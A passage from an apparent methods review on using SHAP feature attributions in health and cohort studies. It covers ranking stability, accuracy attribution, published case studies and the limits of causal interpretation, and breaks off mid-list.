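Correlated features cause further instability, especially in boosted trees. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that the feature chosen first gains a lasting advantage because the errors left for later trees to fit slightly favour it. They tested this with five equally important features correlated at 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, one of the five received a growing share of the group's importance. The share stayed flat when they averaged the attributions of separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

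In simulations, averaging SHAP values across models raised the stability of feature rankings only from 0.958 to about 0.977, on a scale where 1 means that repeated runs agree completely. In a breast cancer dataset, where tumour radius, perimeter and area measure nearly the same thing, averaging over models chosen to differ in the features they use raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925. Averaging over models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, gave 0.862. Because Shapley values are additive, the averaged values are the exact SHAP values of a model that averages the predictions, provided every calculation uses the same background dataset. Researchers who use this method should therefore also report the combined model's accuracy.

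If two equally good models rank systolic and diastolic blood pressure in opposite orders, no single ordering of the pair can be faithful to both. Any ranking method must change the order with the model, misdescribe one of the models, or leave the pair unranked. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turn this argument into a computer-checked proof. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, although this figure doesn't measure how far the features moved. They recommend averaging at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. For many pairs of measurements in a cohort study, a tie would be more informative than an order that depends on the random seed.

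Feature rankings are much more stable in some health and sports studies than in others. *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes* refitted a boosted model to 200 bootstrap samples. The athletes' time over 2,000 metres ranked first or second out of 12 features in the central 95% of the refits. Sitting height was among the top three features in the main analysis, but its rank varied from 2nd to 11th. In *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, a study of nerve pain after shingles, the typical feature's importance varied by only 2.6% of its average over 100 random splits of the data. But random splits of one dataset share many patients, so they understate how much the results might change in a new cohort.

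Different algorithms can also produce similar SHAP rankings. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* compared ten algorithms that predicted poor pain relief after surgery and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between their rankings. Early pain scores dominated in nearly all of them. A few strong predictors can produce such high correlations even when the order of the weaker ones is mostly noise.

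*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared feature rankings across 20 training runs of each model, giving 190 pairs of runs per model. For tree ensembles, the correlation between full rankings of 47 features averaged 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.917 for a linear model. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features. The number of features shared by two top-five lists, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests. Two lists with four features in common would score 0.67, so most pairs of runs differed by at most one feature. Freight data may not behave like health data, but these results suggest that the top of a ranking deserves more trust than the rest.

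A stable global ranking doesn't guarantee stable explanations for individuals. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained neural networks on 4,434 people from the Framingham heart study. A standard network's predictions differed from the median prediction of networks trained on bootstrap samples by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Their new training method reduced this to 5.7 points, yet the SHAP rankings of the standard network and the new one had a correlation of 0.965. A person's SHAP values and the average prediction add up to that person's prediction, so a shift of 8.8 points in predicted risk must change the attributions, the average prediction, or both. The same arithmetic applies to tree models.

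Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend computing bootstrap confidence intervals for individual SHAP values and grouping highly correlated features. This is also sensible advice for cohort studies, because Tree SHAP has no sampling error but doesn't show how the model would change with different participants.

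### Attributing accuracy instead of predictions

A feature can have large SHAP values and still make predictions worse. Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of 12 days for patients with a fever and 8 days for everyone else, and half of the patients have a fever. The average prediction is 10 days, so fever's SHAP value is +2 for patients with a fever and −2 for the rest, and its mean absolute SHAP value is 2. Suppose that in a new hospital, half the patients in each group stay 12 days and half stay 8, so fever is useless for predicting length of stay. The SHAP values are the same, because their calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes.

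To attribute accuracy, researchers apply the Shapley formula to the model's error. A common measure of accuracy is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from predicting the average for everyone. In the new hospital, predicting 10 days for everyone gives a mean squared error of 4. The model is right for half the patients and wrong by 4 days for the other half, so its mean squared error is 8 and its R² is 1 − 8/4 = −1. Fever is the only feature, so its contribution to R² is −1. If all the patients with a fever had stayed 12 days and all the others 8, fever's contribution would have been +1.

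Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, calculate these contributions exactly for boosted trees. For a person with the actual outcome y, feature j reduces the squared error by

2yφⱼ − ψⱼ

Here φⱼ is the ordinary SHAP value, and ψⱼ is the Shapley value obtained by using the square of the expected output, v(S)², as the value function. For a patient with a fever, φ is 2 and ψ is 12² − 10² = 44. If the patient stays 12 days, fever reduces the squared error by 2 × 12 × 2 − 44 = 4. If the patient stays 8 days, the reduction is −12, because the squared error rises from 4 to 16. The feature's share of R² is the sum of these reductions over all patients, divided by the total squared error around the average.

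Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the method on house prices in 20,640 districts of California. Their model has an R² of 0.765, of which median income contributes 0.466, closeness to the ocean 0.115, longitude 0.067 and latitude 0.059. The other five features share the remaining 0.057. These figures support the claim that income accounts for 61% of the variation that the model explains, which a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would not. But R² is calculated on the training data, so some of the credit may reflect overfitting. The method also uses the path-dependent expectation, so the shares can depend on how the trees are arranged.

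The software handles only squared error, which suits outcomes such as blood pressure better than the yes-or-no and survival outcomes of most cohort studies. Lundberg and colleagues had already attributed other kinds of error in 2019, using a background dataset. Their main demonstration used a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, trained on one year of records and tested on the next three. They deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the error attributed to room 6 changed abruptly when the labels were swapped.

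This is stronger evidence than most of the tests above, because the researchers knew which feature was faulty and when. Using the same charts, they also found a data problem at the hospital that nobody had noticed. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first reduced the model's error but later increased it, because new technology and staffing had changed the length of the procedures used to treat it.

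## What cohort studies have done with SHAP

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the standard SHAP plots with data from the first US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES I), whose staff examined 23,808 people between 1971 and 1974. A follow-up study traced who had died by 1992. The two versions of the analysis are easy to confuse. In 2018, they used 14 features for 9,932 people with basic blood test results, and in 2019 they used 79 features for 14,407 people, of whom 4,785 had died. Both models were boosted trees that predict the log hazard of death.

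### Reading the plots

A *summary plot* has one row per feature, in descending order of mean absolute SHAP value. Each row has one dot per person. The dot's horizontal position shows the person's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour shows the value of the feature itself, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values, which is why the plot is also called a beeswarm plot.

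In the 2018 plot, age is in the top row, and its dots change smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right as predicted risk rises with age. Most dots for systolic blood pressure are close to zero, with a thin tail of red dots extending to the right. A bar chart would hide both patterns because it would show each variable as a single bar.

The 2019 plot has many such tails, especially for laboratory tests. An abnormal result can therefore have a large effect on the predictions for a few people even when the test ranks low in the bar chart.

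All the rare, large effects raised the risk. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long. The SHAP calculation doesn't force this result, because a rare value that lowered the risk would produce a tail to the left. But the choice of features may explain part of it. Doctors use most of these tests to detect disease, and NHANES I had no test for exceptional health.

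A *dependence plot* shows one feature in more detail. Each dot is again a person, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If a feature had the same effect on everyone, the dots would form a thin line. Vertical spread means people with the same value get different attributions, usually because the feature interacts with another one. The older *partial dependence plot* shows only the model's average output at each value, so it hides this spread.

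The 2019 dependence plot for body mass index was U-shaped, with a higher predicted risk for both very thin and very heavy people. The plot for systolic pressure showed a wide range of SHAP values among people with a reading of 180 mmHg. When Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots by age, they saw that high pressure added more to the predicted log hazard of younger people. SHAP interaction values confirmed that age accounted for most of the spread. The researchers suggested that high blood pressure may take years to cause fatal complications, so people who develop it early have more time to be harmed.

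The scale of the output can change the age at which a risk factor appears to matter most. Suppose that high blood pressure doubles a death rate of 3 per 1,000 a year at age 45 and raises a rate of 40 per 1,000 by a quarter at age 75. The log hazard rises more at age 45 (0.69) than at age 75 (0.22), but the number of added deaths per 1,000 a year is smaller at age 45 (3) than at age 75 (10). A plot of log hazards could therefore lead a health service to underestimate the number of deaths linked to high blood pressure in old age.

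The same caution applies to the 2019 result on sex. The model gave men a higher risk than women at every age, and the interaction between age and sex made the gap widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues considered heart disease a plausible reason, since it kills more men than women around that age. But the gap is measured in log hazards, so the difference in the number of deaths could be largest at another age.

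### Patients with kidney disease

The 2019 paper also analysed the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort, which follows people with chronic kidney disease through annual visits at seven US clinical centres. The data covered 3,939 patients, 10,745 visits and 333 features. Boosted trees predicted whether a patient would reach end-stage disease (kidneys working at 10–15% of normal capacity) within four years of a visit.

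In the dependence plot for systolic pressure, the predicted risk began to rise at about 125 mmHg, close to where it rose in the mortality model. This is not a safe limit for patients. The pressure at which the dots cross zero is not a safe limit either, because zero represents the average prediction in a group of people who were already ill.

The plot also had vertical spread, partly related to blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. A high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more in patients who also had high blood urea nitrogen. Lundberg and colleagues saw this as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up loss of kidney function. The support is modest, because infections and other illnesses can raise both measurements.

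They then applied principal component analysis, a technique for finding the main directions in which data vary, to the patients' SHAP values. The two main directions corresponded largely to blood creatinine and urine protein. Doctors already measure these together to assess kidney disease, which is reassuring about the model. However, both tests measure how damaged the kidneys are, so their high attributions do little to identify the cause of the damage.

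### Searching a biobank for new risk factors

In *Combining machine learning and conventional statistical approaches for risk factor discovery*, Madakkatel, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used SHAP to look for risk factors without choosing candidates in advance. Their data came from UK Biobank, a cohort of British volunteers aged 37 to 73 when they joined. The analysis included 11,639 predictors and 502,506 people, 14,421 of whom died during a median follow-up of seven years.

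One cohort study used CatBoost to train boosted trees and reached an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hospital diagnoses made up 98% of the predictors, and one of the important ones was palliative care. Doctors often arrange palliative care for patients they expect to die, so codes like this one probably help explain the high AUC.

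Madakkatel and colleagues kept every predictor that accounted for at least 0.05% of the total mean absolute SHAP, which left 218. They removed near-duplicates, such as left-leg fat percentage when the right leg was already included, leaving 193. A model with only these predictors had the same AUC. They then tested each predictor in Cox models, using a fifth of the participants whom they had kept out of training. The adjusted models accounted for age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation, assessment centre and month of birth.

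| Result in the Cox models | Predictors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with death after adjustment | 166 | smoking, education, physical activity |
| Associated only before adjustment | 19 | knee pain, hearing difficulties, time at current address |
| Not associated in either model | 8 | cheese intake, handedness, use of a gas fire |

Knee pain and hearing difficulties become more common with age, which may be why their associations disappeared after adjustment. Knee pain ranked above some cancer diagnoses, even though the boosted model could also use age directly. A split on knee pain partly separates older people from younger ones, so knee pain can receive some of the credit that would otherwise go to age.

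The second most important feature was age at cancer diagnosis. It was missing for 84% of participants, because only people who had had cancer had a value. Tree models can treat a missing value as information, so this feature also indicated who had had cancer. Someone who saw only its name on a bar chart might wrongly attribute its importance to the timing of the diagnosis.

The researchers searched for interactions that might explain why the model had picked up the eight predictors with no association. They found one between acid reflux and high blood pressure, with a P value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong in one test out of 50. But pairing the eight predictors with all the others takes about 1,500 tests, so we would expect around 30 such results by chance.

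The Cox models could also miss real patterns. Tea drinking had no linear association with death after adjustment, but people who drank one to seven cups a day had lower mortality than those who drank none or a great deal. The boosted trees had identified both tea and body mass index as important. A penalised linear model missed body mass index, probably because its relationship with death is curved.

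Madakkatel and colleagues recommend the method as a first stage, followed by replication and more detailed modelling. They state that they can't establish causal effects and that confounding probably explains some of the 166 remaining associations. Their design is still a good example for other cohort studies because they tested the SHAP ranking in people whose data were not used to build the model and reported the predictors that failed.

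### Deaths in three ageing studies

Yan (2025), in *Revisiting the social determinants of health with explainable AI*, compared people over 50 in the US Health and Retirement Study (HRS), the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE) and the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing (ELSA). The features included income, childhood adversity and health behaviour, but no biological measurements. LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, predicted deaths best of the methods Yan tried. The last column of the table lists the features, other than age and gender, with a mean absolute SHAP value above 0.1.

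| Cohort | People | Died | AUC, all features | AUC, age and gender only | Other leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRS | 13,210 | 31.6% | 0.820 | 0.790 | little moderate activity, little vigorous activity, past smoking, income, wealth, anxious personality |
| SHARE | 17,818 | 21.4% | 0.815 | 0.806 | current smoking, wealth, mother's education |
| ELSA | 8,389 | 16.9% | 0.832 | 0.818 | little vigorous activity, income, low occupational status, daily discrimination, current smoking, past smoking, low education, low life satisfaction |

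Yan concludes that age and gender matter everywhere, while the importance of other risk factors depends on the country. Some of the differences may arise because mean absolute SHAP depends on how common a risk factor is in the sample. Current smokers made up 48% of the SHARE sample, 18% of ELSA and 12% of HRS, and Yan suggests that this is why current smoking stands out in SHARE.

A short calculation supports this explanation. If a yes-or-no feature adds d to the log odds of everyone who has it, and a share p of people have it, its SHAP value is d(1 − p) for those people and −dp for the rest. The mean absolute SHAP is therefore 2p(1 − p)d. Suppose that smoking adds 0.4 to the log odds of death in all three cohorts. Its mean absolute SHAP would be 0.20 in SHARE, 0.12 in ELSA and 0.08 in HRS. With a cut-off of 0.1, smoking would count as a leading risk factor in SHARE and ELSA but not in HRS.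 Yan found this pattern, which could therefore arise even if smoking added the same risk in all three cohorts.

The choice of features also affects the comparison. HRS had 61 features and the other two cohorts had 25 each. Yan notes that income may rank higher in ELSA because the English data had no separate measure of wealth, which could have received some of the attribution.

Yan also reports that age matters least to the predictions for people between 60 and 75 and more for younger or older people. This pattern is not evidence that age is less relevant to survival at 65, because it could appear even if each extra year raised the predicted risk by the same amount. SHAP values are measured from the average prediction, so people of roughly average age get an age attribution near zero.

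Yan describes SHAP values as shifts in the predicted probability of death, but the mean absolute SHAP value for age is above 1.5 among people over 80. A probability can't change by more than 1, so these values are almost certainly in log odds.

The long list for ELSA deserves particular caution. On Yan's main measure of accuracy, which suits rare outcomes better than the AUC, the full ELSA model scored 0.533 and the model with only age and gender 0.529, a difference smaller than the standard error. Yet ELSA had more features above the cut-off than either of the other cohorts. Yan calculated the SHAP values on the training and test data combined, so some of these features may reflect chance patterns the trees learned. A bar chart alone does not show how little the extra features improved the predictions.

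### Predicting live births

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, checked more carefully where their model's accuracy came from. They studied 7,773 egg retrievals at a fertility centre in Guangxi, China, and predicted whether each would lead to at least one live birth. Boosted trees with eight features had an AUC of 0.762. When the researchers trained the model on treatments from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on those from 2023 and 2024, the AUC fell to 0.712.

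The woman's age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.494 and embryo quality had 0.451, both much higher than for any other feature. The dependence plot for age changed direction most sharply between 38 and 40. To see whether using trees gave an advantage, Fu and colleagues compared them with logistic regression, using only information available before treatment. The AUC was 0.693 for the trees and 0.691 for the regression, so the higher accuracy of the full model came from adding information about the embryos.

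The feature called "embryo quality" has five levels, which combine the number of embryos transferred with the number rated as high quality. The top level means that doctors transferred two good embryos, while one good embryo scores only 3. A high SHAP value could reflect better embryos, the decision to transfer two, or both. A patient can't tell from the plot whether having a second embryo transferred would help her, and carrying twins has its own risks.

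The researchers used gain to choose the eight features before calculating any SHAP values. *Chronic conditions and aortic disease risk*, a UK Biobank study, did the same. It started with 329 variables, kept the ten with the highest gain for each outcome, and then explained the final model with SHAP. Gain is inconsistent, as the fever and cough example showed, and SHAP can't restore a feature that was already removed for low gain. In studies like these, the consistency theorem covers the explanation of the final model but not the choice of which "risk factors" to include in it.

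### Proxies and errors in health records

Cohort researchers plan what to measure, whereas health records contain whatever doctors and nurses entered. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the records of tens of millions of American patients to predict who would have a heart attack or be diagnosed with diabetes, hypertension or chronic lung disease within three years. The AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.94. The researchers could not use Tree SHAP on neural networks, but the lessons apply equally to tree models.

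In a study by Grout and colleagues, one of the top predictors of a heart attack was an assessment of the patient's risk of falling. They suggest that the assessment, which does not itself cause heart attacks, was a proxy for old age and frailty, since staff are more likely to assess patients who seem unsteady. Similarly, chest X-rays predicted a diagnosis of lung disease, perhaps because doctors order them when they already suspect a problem.

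SHAP also helped the researchers find an error. In the first hypertension model, several blood pressure drugs had high SHAP values. The model was supposed to predict new diagnoses, so the researchers had tried to exclude anyone who was taking these drugs without a recorded diagnosis of hypertension. Some of these patients remained in the data because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drugs and their categories. They probably had hypertension already, which made them easy to classify. After the researchers removed them and retrained the model, its AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922.

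Overall accuracy would not have revealed this problem, and if anything it made the faulty model look better. If the researchers had published the first ranking as a list of risk factors, readers might have concluded that blood pressure drugs cause hypertension.

A clinician reviewed the top features of each model and suggested changes, and the researchers retrained the model until the clinician was satisfied. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but the clinician could have objected to a surprising feature whether it was an error or a discovery. It is therefore less impressive that the final models relied on known risk factors.

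Proxies can also hide a feature's importance. Grout and colleagues could predict a patient's gender from the rest of the record with 98% accuracy, because so many tests and diagnoses apply to only one sex. A model can therefore use information about gender even if SHAP attributes little to the "gender" feature. The same is true of age, which they could predict to within four years on average.

### How common SHAP is

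SHAP's use varies widely between fields. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 scoping review, found that 22 of 65 studies used a method designed to explain predictions. Of these, 21 used SHAP, and the numbers rose markedly in 2025. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 AI studies on kidney disease, found that only 16 reported such a method and seven used SHAP. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found that 64 studies predicting outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis reported an explanation method, most often SHAP.

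Researchers mostly use SHAP to rank features. The sepsis review found that few studies connected their explanations to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did. In a small survey of medical papers, *CLE-SH* (2024) found that 81.8% included no dependence plot. Readers of those papers could learn, for example, that blood pressure was important to a model, but not at what level the predicted risk began to rise or whether it rose equally for everyone. Only one paper in the survey applied statistical methods to the SHAP values, and it used them for dimensionality reduction, not to test the results.

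### How researchers word their findings

Islam, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the risk of hypertension using machine learning algorithms*, analysed a survey of 612 people in Hawassa, Ethiopia. They report that SHAP revealed "the associated risk factors of developing HTN" (hypertension), including age, weight, income and salt. But the survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show who went on to develop hypertension. Some participants were already taking medication for it and may have changed their diet after the diagnosis.

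The model may also be less useful than it appears. Islam and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.8% and a recall of 97% on a test set of 39 people with hypertension and 144 without. Recall is normally the share of people with a disease whom the model identifies, but the published figures fit this test set only if recall refers to the people without hypertension. In that case the model identified about 23 of the 39 people who had it. An explanation of why a model flags people as hypertensive is less useful if the model misses two-fifths of the cases.

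Other papers use causal language in one place and withdraw it in another. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* has "determinants" in its title, but its text describes the SHAP rankings as hypothesis-generating and specific to the model. A paper on brain haemorrhage, *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, ends its section "SHAP and causal inference analysis" by warning that SHAP does not infer causality. Someone who reads only titles, headings and abstracts could miss both warnings.

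*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* studied people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It cautions that a highly ranked predictor may be a marker of severe disease or complicated treatment rather than something that determines how well the drug works. This is more useful than a general disclaimer because it gives readers a specific alternative explanation.

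In their 2026 paper, Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claims that they have seen in published applied papers:

- a feature caused the prediction
- raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution
- one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon

Sarpong and Commey reject all three claims unless researchers make strong additional assumptions. The first is the easiest to defend, because a model's inputs do cause its output. The second is wrong even about the model, since a SHAP value measures a difference from the average prediction, not the effect of adding one unit to an input. The third is the most likely to mislead in epidemiology, because it turns a ranking of a model's inputs into a ranking of the causes of disease. Sarpong and Commey don't say how often each claim appears.

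The closest available count of how papers interpret SHAP comes from business research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. Of these, 97.8% interpreted the size of the attributions and 75.4% their direction. The reviewers classified the interpretations in 42.5% of the papers as problematic. One of their examples is a claim that feature rankings give policymakers evidence for how to improve an outcome.

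Nobody seems to have published a similar count for health research. The business figure may not apply there, because medical journals have their own reporting rules and epidemiologists learn early about confounding. The examples above show that causal wording occurs in health papers, but not how common it is.

### The surge in formulaic papers

Large, open health datasets have also attracted a lot of weak research. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition using NHANES, the modern survey series that began with NHANES I. They found 341 over a decade, with an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 before 9 October. Many of the papers ignored other relevant factors, did not correct for testing many hypotheses, or used only some of the available years without explaining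 why.

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that examined the same exposure and outcome as at least one other paper. Three exposure-outcome pairs had six papers each. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked at 36 datasets and found signs that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale, had exploited nine of them, including NHANES and UK Biobank. The number of papers using these datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted. Honest researchers may also have started to use the data more, so the excess is not a count of fraudulent papers. But Spick and colleagues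 found more formulaic titles, and they link the growth partly to AI-assisted writing.

None of these studies measured the use of SHAP. Spick and colleagues counted papers by dataset, regardless of method. The redundant papers mostly used logistic regression. Suchak and colleagues looked for analyses of one predictor at a time, whereas a typical SHAP study puts dozens of features into one model. So these figures can't show that SHAP caused the surge, or even that it was common in the papers counted.

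SHAP would not necessarily fix the weaknesses they describe, either. An analyst can download a dataset, choose an outcome, train boosted trees and produce a ranked list of "risk factors" in an afternoon. Using many features addresses the complaint that single-predictor studies ignore other factors. But the ranking has no built-in correction for chance findings, and the analyst can still choose whichever years or subgroups give the most interesting plot. Byrne and Stender (2025) report in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar NHANES manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, and urge editors and reviewers to learn to recognise the formula.

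## What a causal claim about a risk factor requires

Suppose a cohort study gives physical inactivity a large positive SHAP value, and a health agency concludes that getting people to exercise would prevent disease. The agency has accepted five claims:

- The SHAP values correctly describe how the model uses inactivity.
- The model correctly describes how risk differs between active and inactive people.
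- Inactivity causes that difference.
- The SHAP value measures the whole effect of inactivity.
- An exercise programme would change people's risk as much as the study's comparison suggests.

Researchers can check the first two claims by refitting the model and testing its predictions on new people. Accurate predictions do little to support the other three, but causal wording often implies that they are true. For example, *SHAP-interpretable machine learning integrating exposures and multi-omics reveals immune alterations and biomarkers*, a study of lung cancer and chronic lung disease, uses SHAP values from one year of regional data to evaluate the "driving effects" of pollution, smoking and other exposures.

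### One model, several kinds of effect

Epidemiologists knew about this problem before SHAP existed. In a typical paper, Table 1 describes the participants, and Table 2 lists the coefficients from a regression on the main exposure and everything the researchers adjusted for. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) shows that these coefficients should not all be read as the same kind of effect, even if the model is correct.

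Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

In the causal graph, age affects smoking, both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke. Smoking and age confound the effect of HIV on stroke, so adjusting for them makes the HIV coefficient, β₁, the total effect of HIV. But HIV mediates part of smoking's effect. Because the model holds HIV fixed, the smoking coefficient, β₂, leaves out any harm that smoking does by making infection more likely. β₂ is a *direct effect*, the part of an effect that doesn't pass through the mediators in the model. Similarly, the age coefficient, β₃, leaves out any effect that age has through smoking and HIV.

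Now suppose that an unmeasured factor, such as chronic stress, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because stress is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The smoking coefficient is wrong because it includes some of the harm from stress. The age coefficient is also wrong, even though age and stress are unrelated in the population. Both affect smoking, which makes smoking a collider, so age and stress become correlated among people who smoke the same amount.

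| Coefficient | If the graph is complete | If stress also affects smoking and stroke |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect |
| Smoking | Direct effect | Confounded by stress |
| Age | Direct effect | Biased by adjusting for a collider |

Readers can make the same mistake with a SHAP ranking. For a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of feature i is βᵢ times the difference between the person's value and the average. The SHAP values for smoking in a smoker and a non-smoker therefore differ by exactly β₂, the smoking coefficient, and the bar chart is based on the same coefficients as Table 2. A tree ensemble has no such coefficients, but it also estimates what each feature contributes alongside all the others. In a regression study, researchers have usually chosen the adjustments for at least one main exposure. A SHAP study that includes every available variable may have no main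 exposure, so perhaps none of the bars represents a total effect.

Interactions can also be confounded. For example, HIV might raise the risk of stroke more in smokers only because smokers are more stressed. The model could correctly estimate the effect of HIV in smokers and in non-smokers, but quitting smoking would not change how much HIV harms a person. A large SHAP interaction value for HIV and smoking would therefore not show that the two act together biologically.

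Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the effect of the main exposure, or fitting a separate model for each variable. In their first graph, a model for the total effect of smoking would adjust for age but not HIV. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, calls the coefficients of adjustment variables "not worth reporting". That seems too strict, because a direct effect of smoking can help other researchers estimate how far off the results of a study that didn't measure smoking might be.

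Westreich and Greenland also worried that researchers avoided flexible models because they wanted a simple table, and these models have no simple coefficients to put in one. With SHAP, researchers can use a flexible model and still report one number for each variable.

### Inactivity and blood pressure

In the next example, half the population is inactive. Inactivity raises average systolic pressure from 120 to 130 mmHg and affects disease only through blood pressure. Each extra mmHg adds 0.02 to the log hazard, so the total effect of inactivity is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which corresponds to a 22% higher hazard.

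With accurate data on both features, a model would learn that log hazard = 0.02 × blood pressure. It would not use inactivity, which adds no information once blood pressure is known. The table gives the expected log hazard and SHAP values for an inactive person with a blood pressure of 130.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only inactivity known | 2.5 | 2.6 |
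| Only blood pressure known | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Both known | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SHAP value of inactivity | 0 | 0.05 |
| SHAP value of blood pressure | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The marginal SHAP value of inactivity is zero, although inactivity is the root cause of higher blood pressure in half the population. *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19* (2022) explains that marginal SHAP values represent only direct effects, so they miss root causes that act indirectly.

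The conditional value is 0.05 for an inactive person and −0.05 for an active one. Neither rule gives the total effect of 0.2. The conditional values differ by only half that, 0.1, because the conditional rule credits inactivity only when it is revealed before blood pressure.

If the researchers left blood pressure out, the model would predict a log hazard about 0.2 higher for inactive people than for active people. The SHAP values for activity would be 0.1 and −0.1 respectively, and the difference would equal the total effect. This model would predict disease less accurately but would be better suited to the agency's question.

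Even in a randomised trial, the SHAP values from a model like the first would not measure the causal effect of inactivity. Suppose researchers assigned half the participants to exercise, measured everyone's blood pressure a year later, and trained a model on inactivity and blood pressure. The marginal SHAP value of inactivity would still be zero, while a simple comparison of the two groups would show the full effect of 0.2.

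The same data could also arise if high blood pressure made people feel unwell and stop exercising. Half the population would still be inactive, with an average pressure of 130 compared with 120 for the rest. The model and all the SHAP values would be the same, but the total effect of inactivity on blood pressure would be zero. No calculation that uses only these data and this model can tell the two situations apart.

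*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" that help to describe this result. Inactivity is *functionally* irrelevant because the model's output doesn't depend on it. It is *conditionally* irrelevant because it adds no information about disease once blood pressure is known. It is *marginally* relevant because inactive people fall ill more often. All three statements are true whichever way the causal arrow between inactivity and blood pressure points, but whether inactivity is *causally* relevant depends on that direction.

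### A confounder and a collider

An unmeasured confounder can reverse the sign of a SHAP value, as in this example, which uses invented numbers based on the aspirin users in the Tehran cohort.

Suppose aspirin lowers everyone's risk of a disease by a quarter. Half the population is at high risk, with a 20% chance of falling ill without aspirin and 15% with it. The other half has a 4% chance without aspirin and 3% with it. Doctors recognise the high-risk people, 80% of whom take aspirin, compared with 20% of the rest. As a result, 12.6% of aspirin users fall ill, compared with 7.2% of non-users.

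If the dataset doesn't include the doctors' assessment, the model can learn only the difference in risk between aspirin users and non-users. Aspirin gets a SHAP value of +2.7 percentage points in users and −2.7 in non-users, so it appears to raise the risk by 5.4 points. In reality, the population's risk would be 12% if nobody took aspirin and 9% if everyone did.

Adding more features can create a false association too. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes:

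glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

In this example, diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. What patients eat that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, but both affect glucose, so glucose is a collider. A large breakfast can explain a high reading in a patient without diabetes. The table shows the formula's results for three patients who all have a glucose reading of 130.

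| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes | Conditional SHAP value of carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 99% | +41 points |
| 60 g | 21% | +2 points |
| 100 g | less than 0.1% | −9 points |

Breakfast is a useful input to the model because it helps show how much of the glucose came from food. But someone who read the SHAP values as causal effects would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. In a second simulated example, Martin and Haufe include blood glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index then appears to lower the probability of diabetes, although people with a high index were more likely to have the disease.

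Cohort studies can avoid some colliders by recruiting healthy people and using only measurements taken before anyone falls ill, but others remain. In the stroke example, smoking is a collider for age and stress even though people start smoking long before a stroke.

### When a SHAP contrast equals a causal effect

The quantity to compare with a causal effect is a *contrast*: the difference between an exposure's SHAP values in two people who have different exposures but are otherwise alike. Under the marginal rule, this contrast equals the total effect if six conditions hold:

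- The other features account for all confounding between the exposure and the disease. Epidemiologists call this *exchangeability*.
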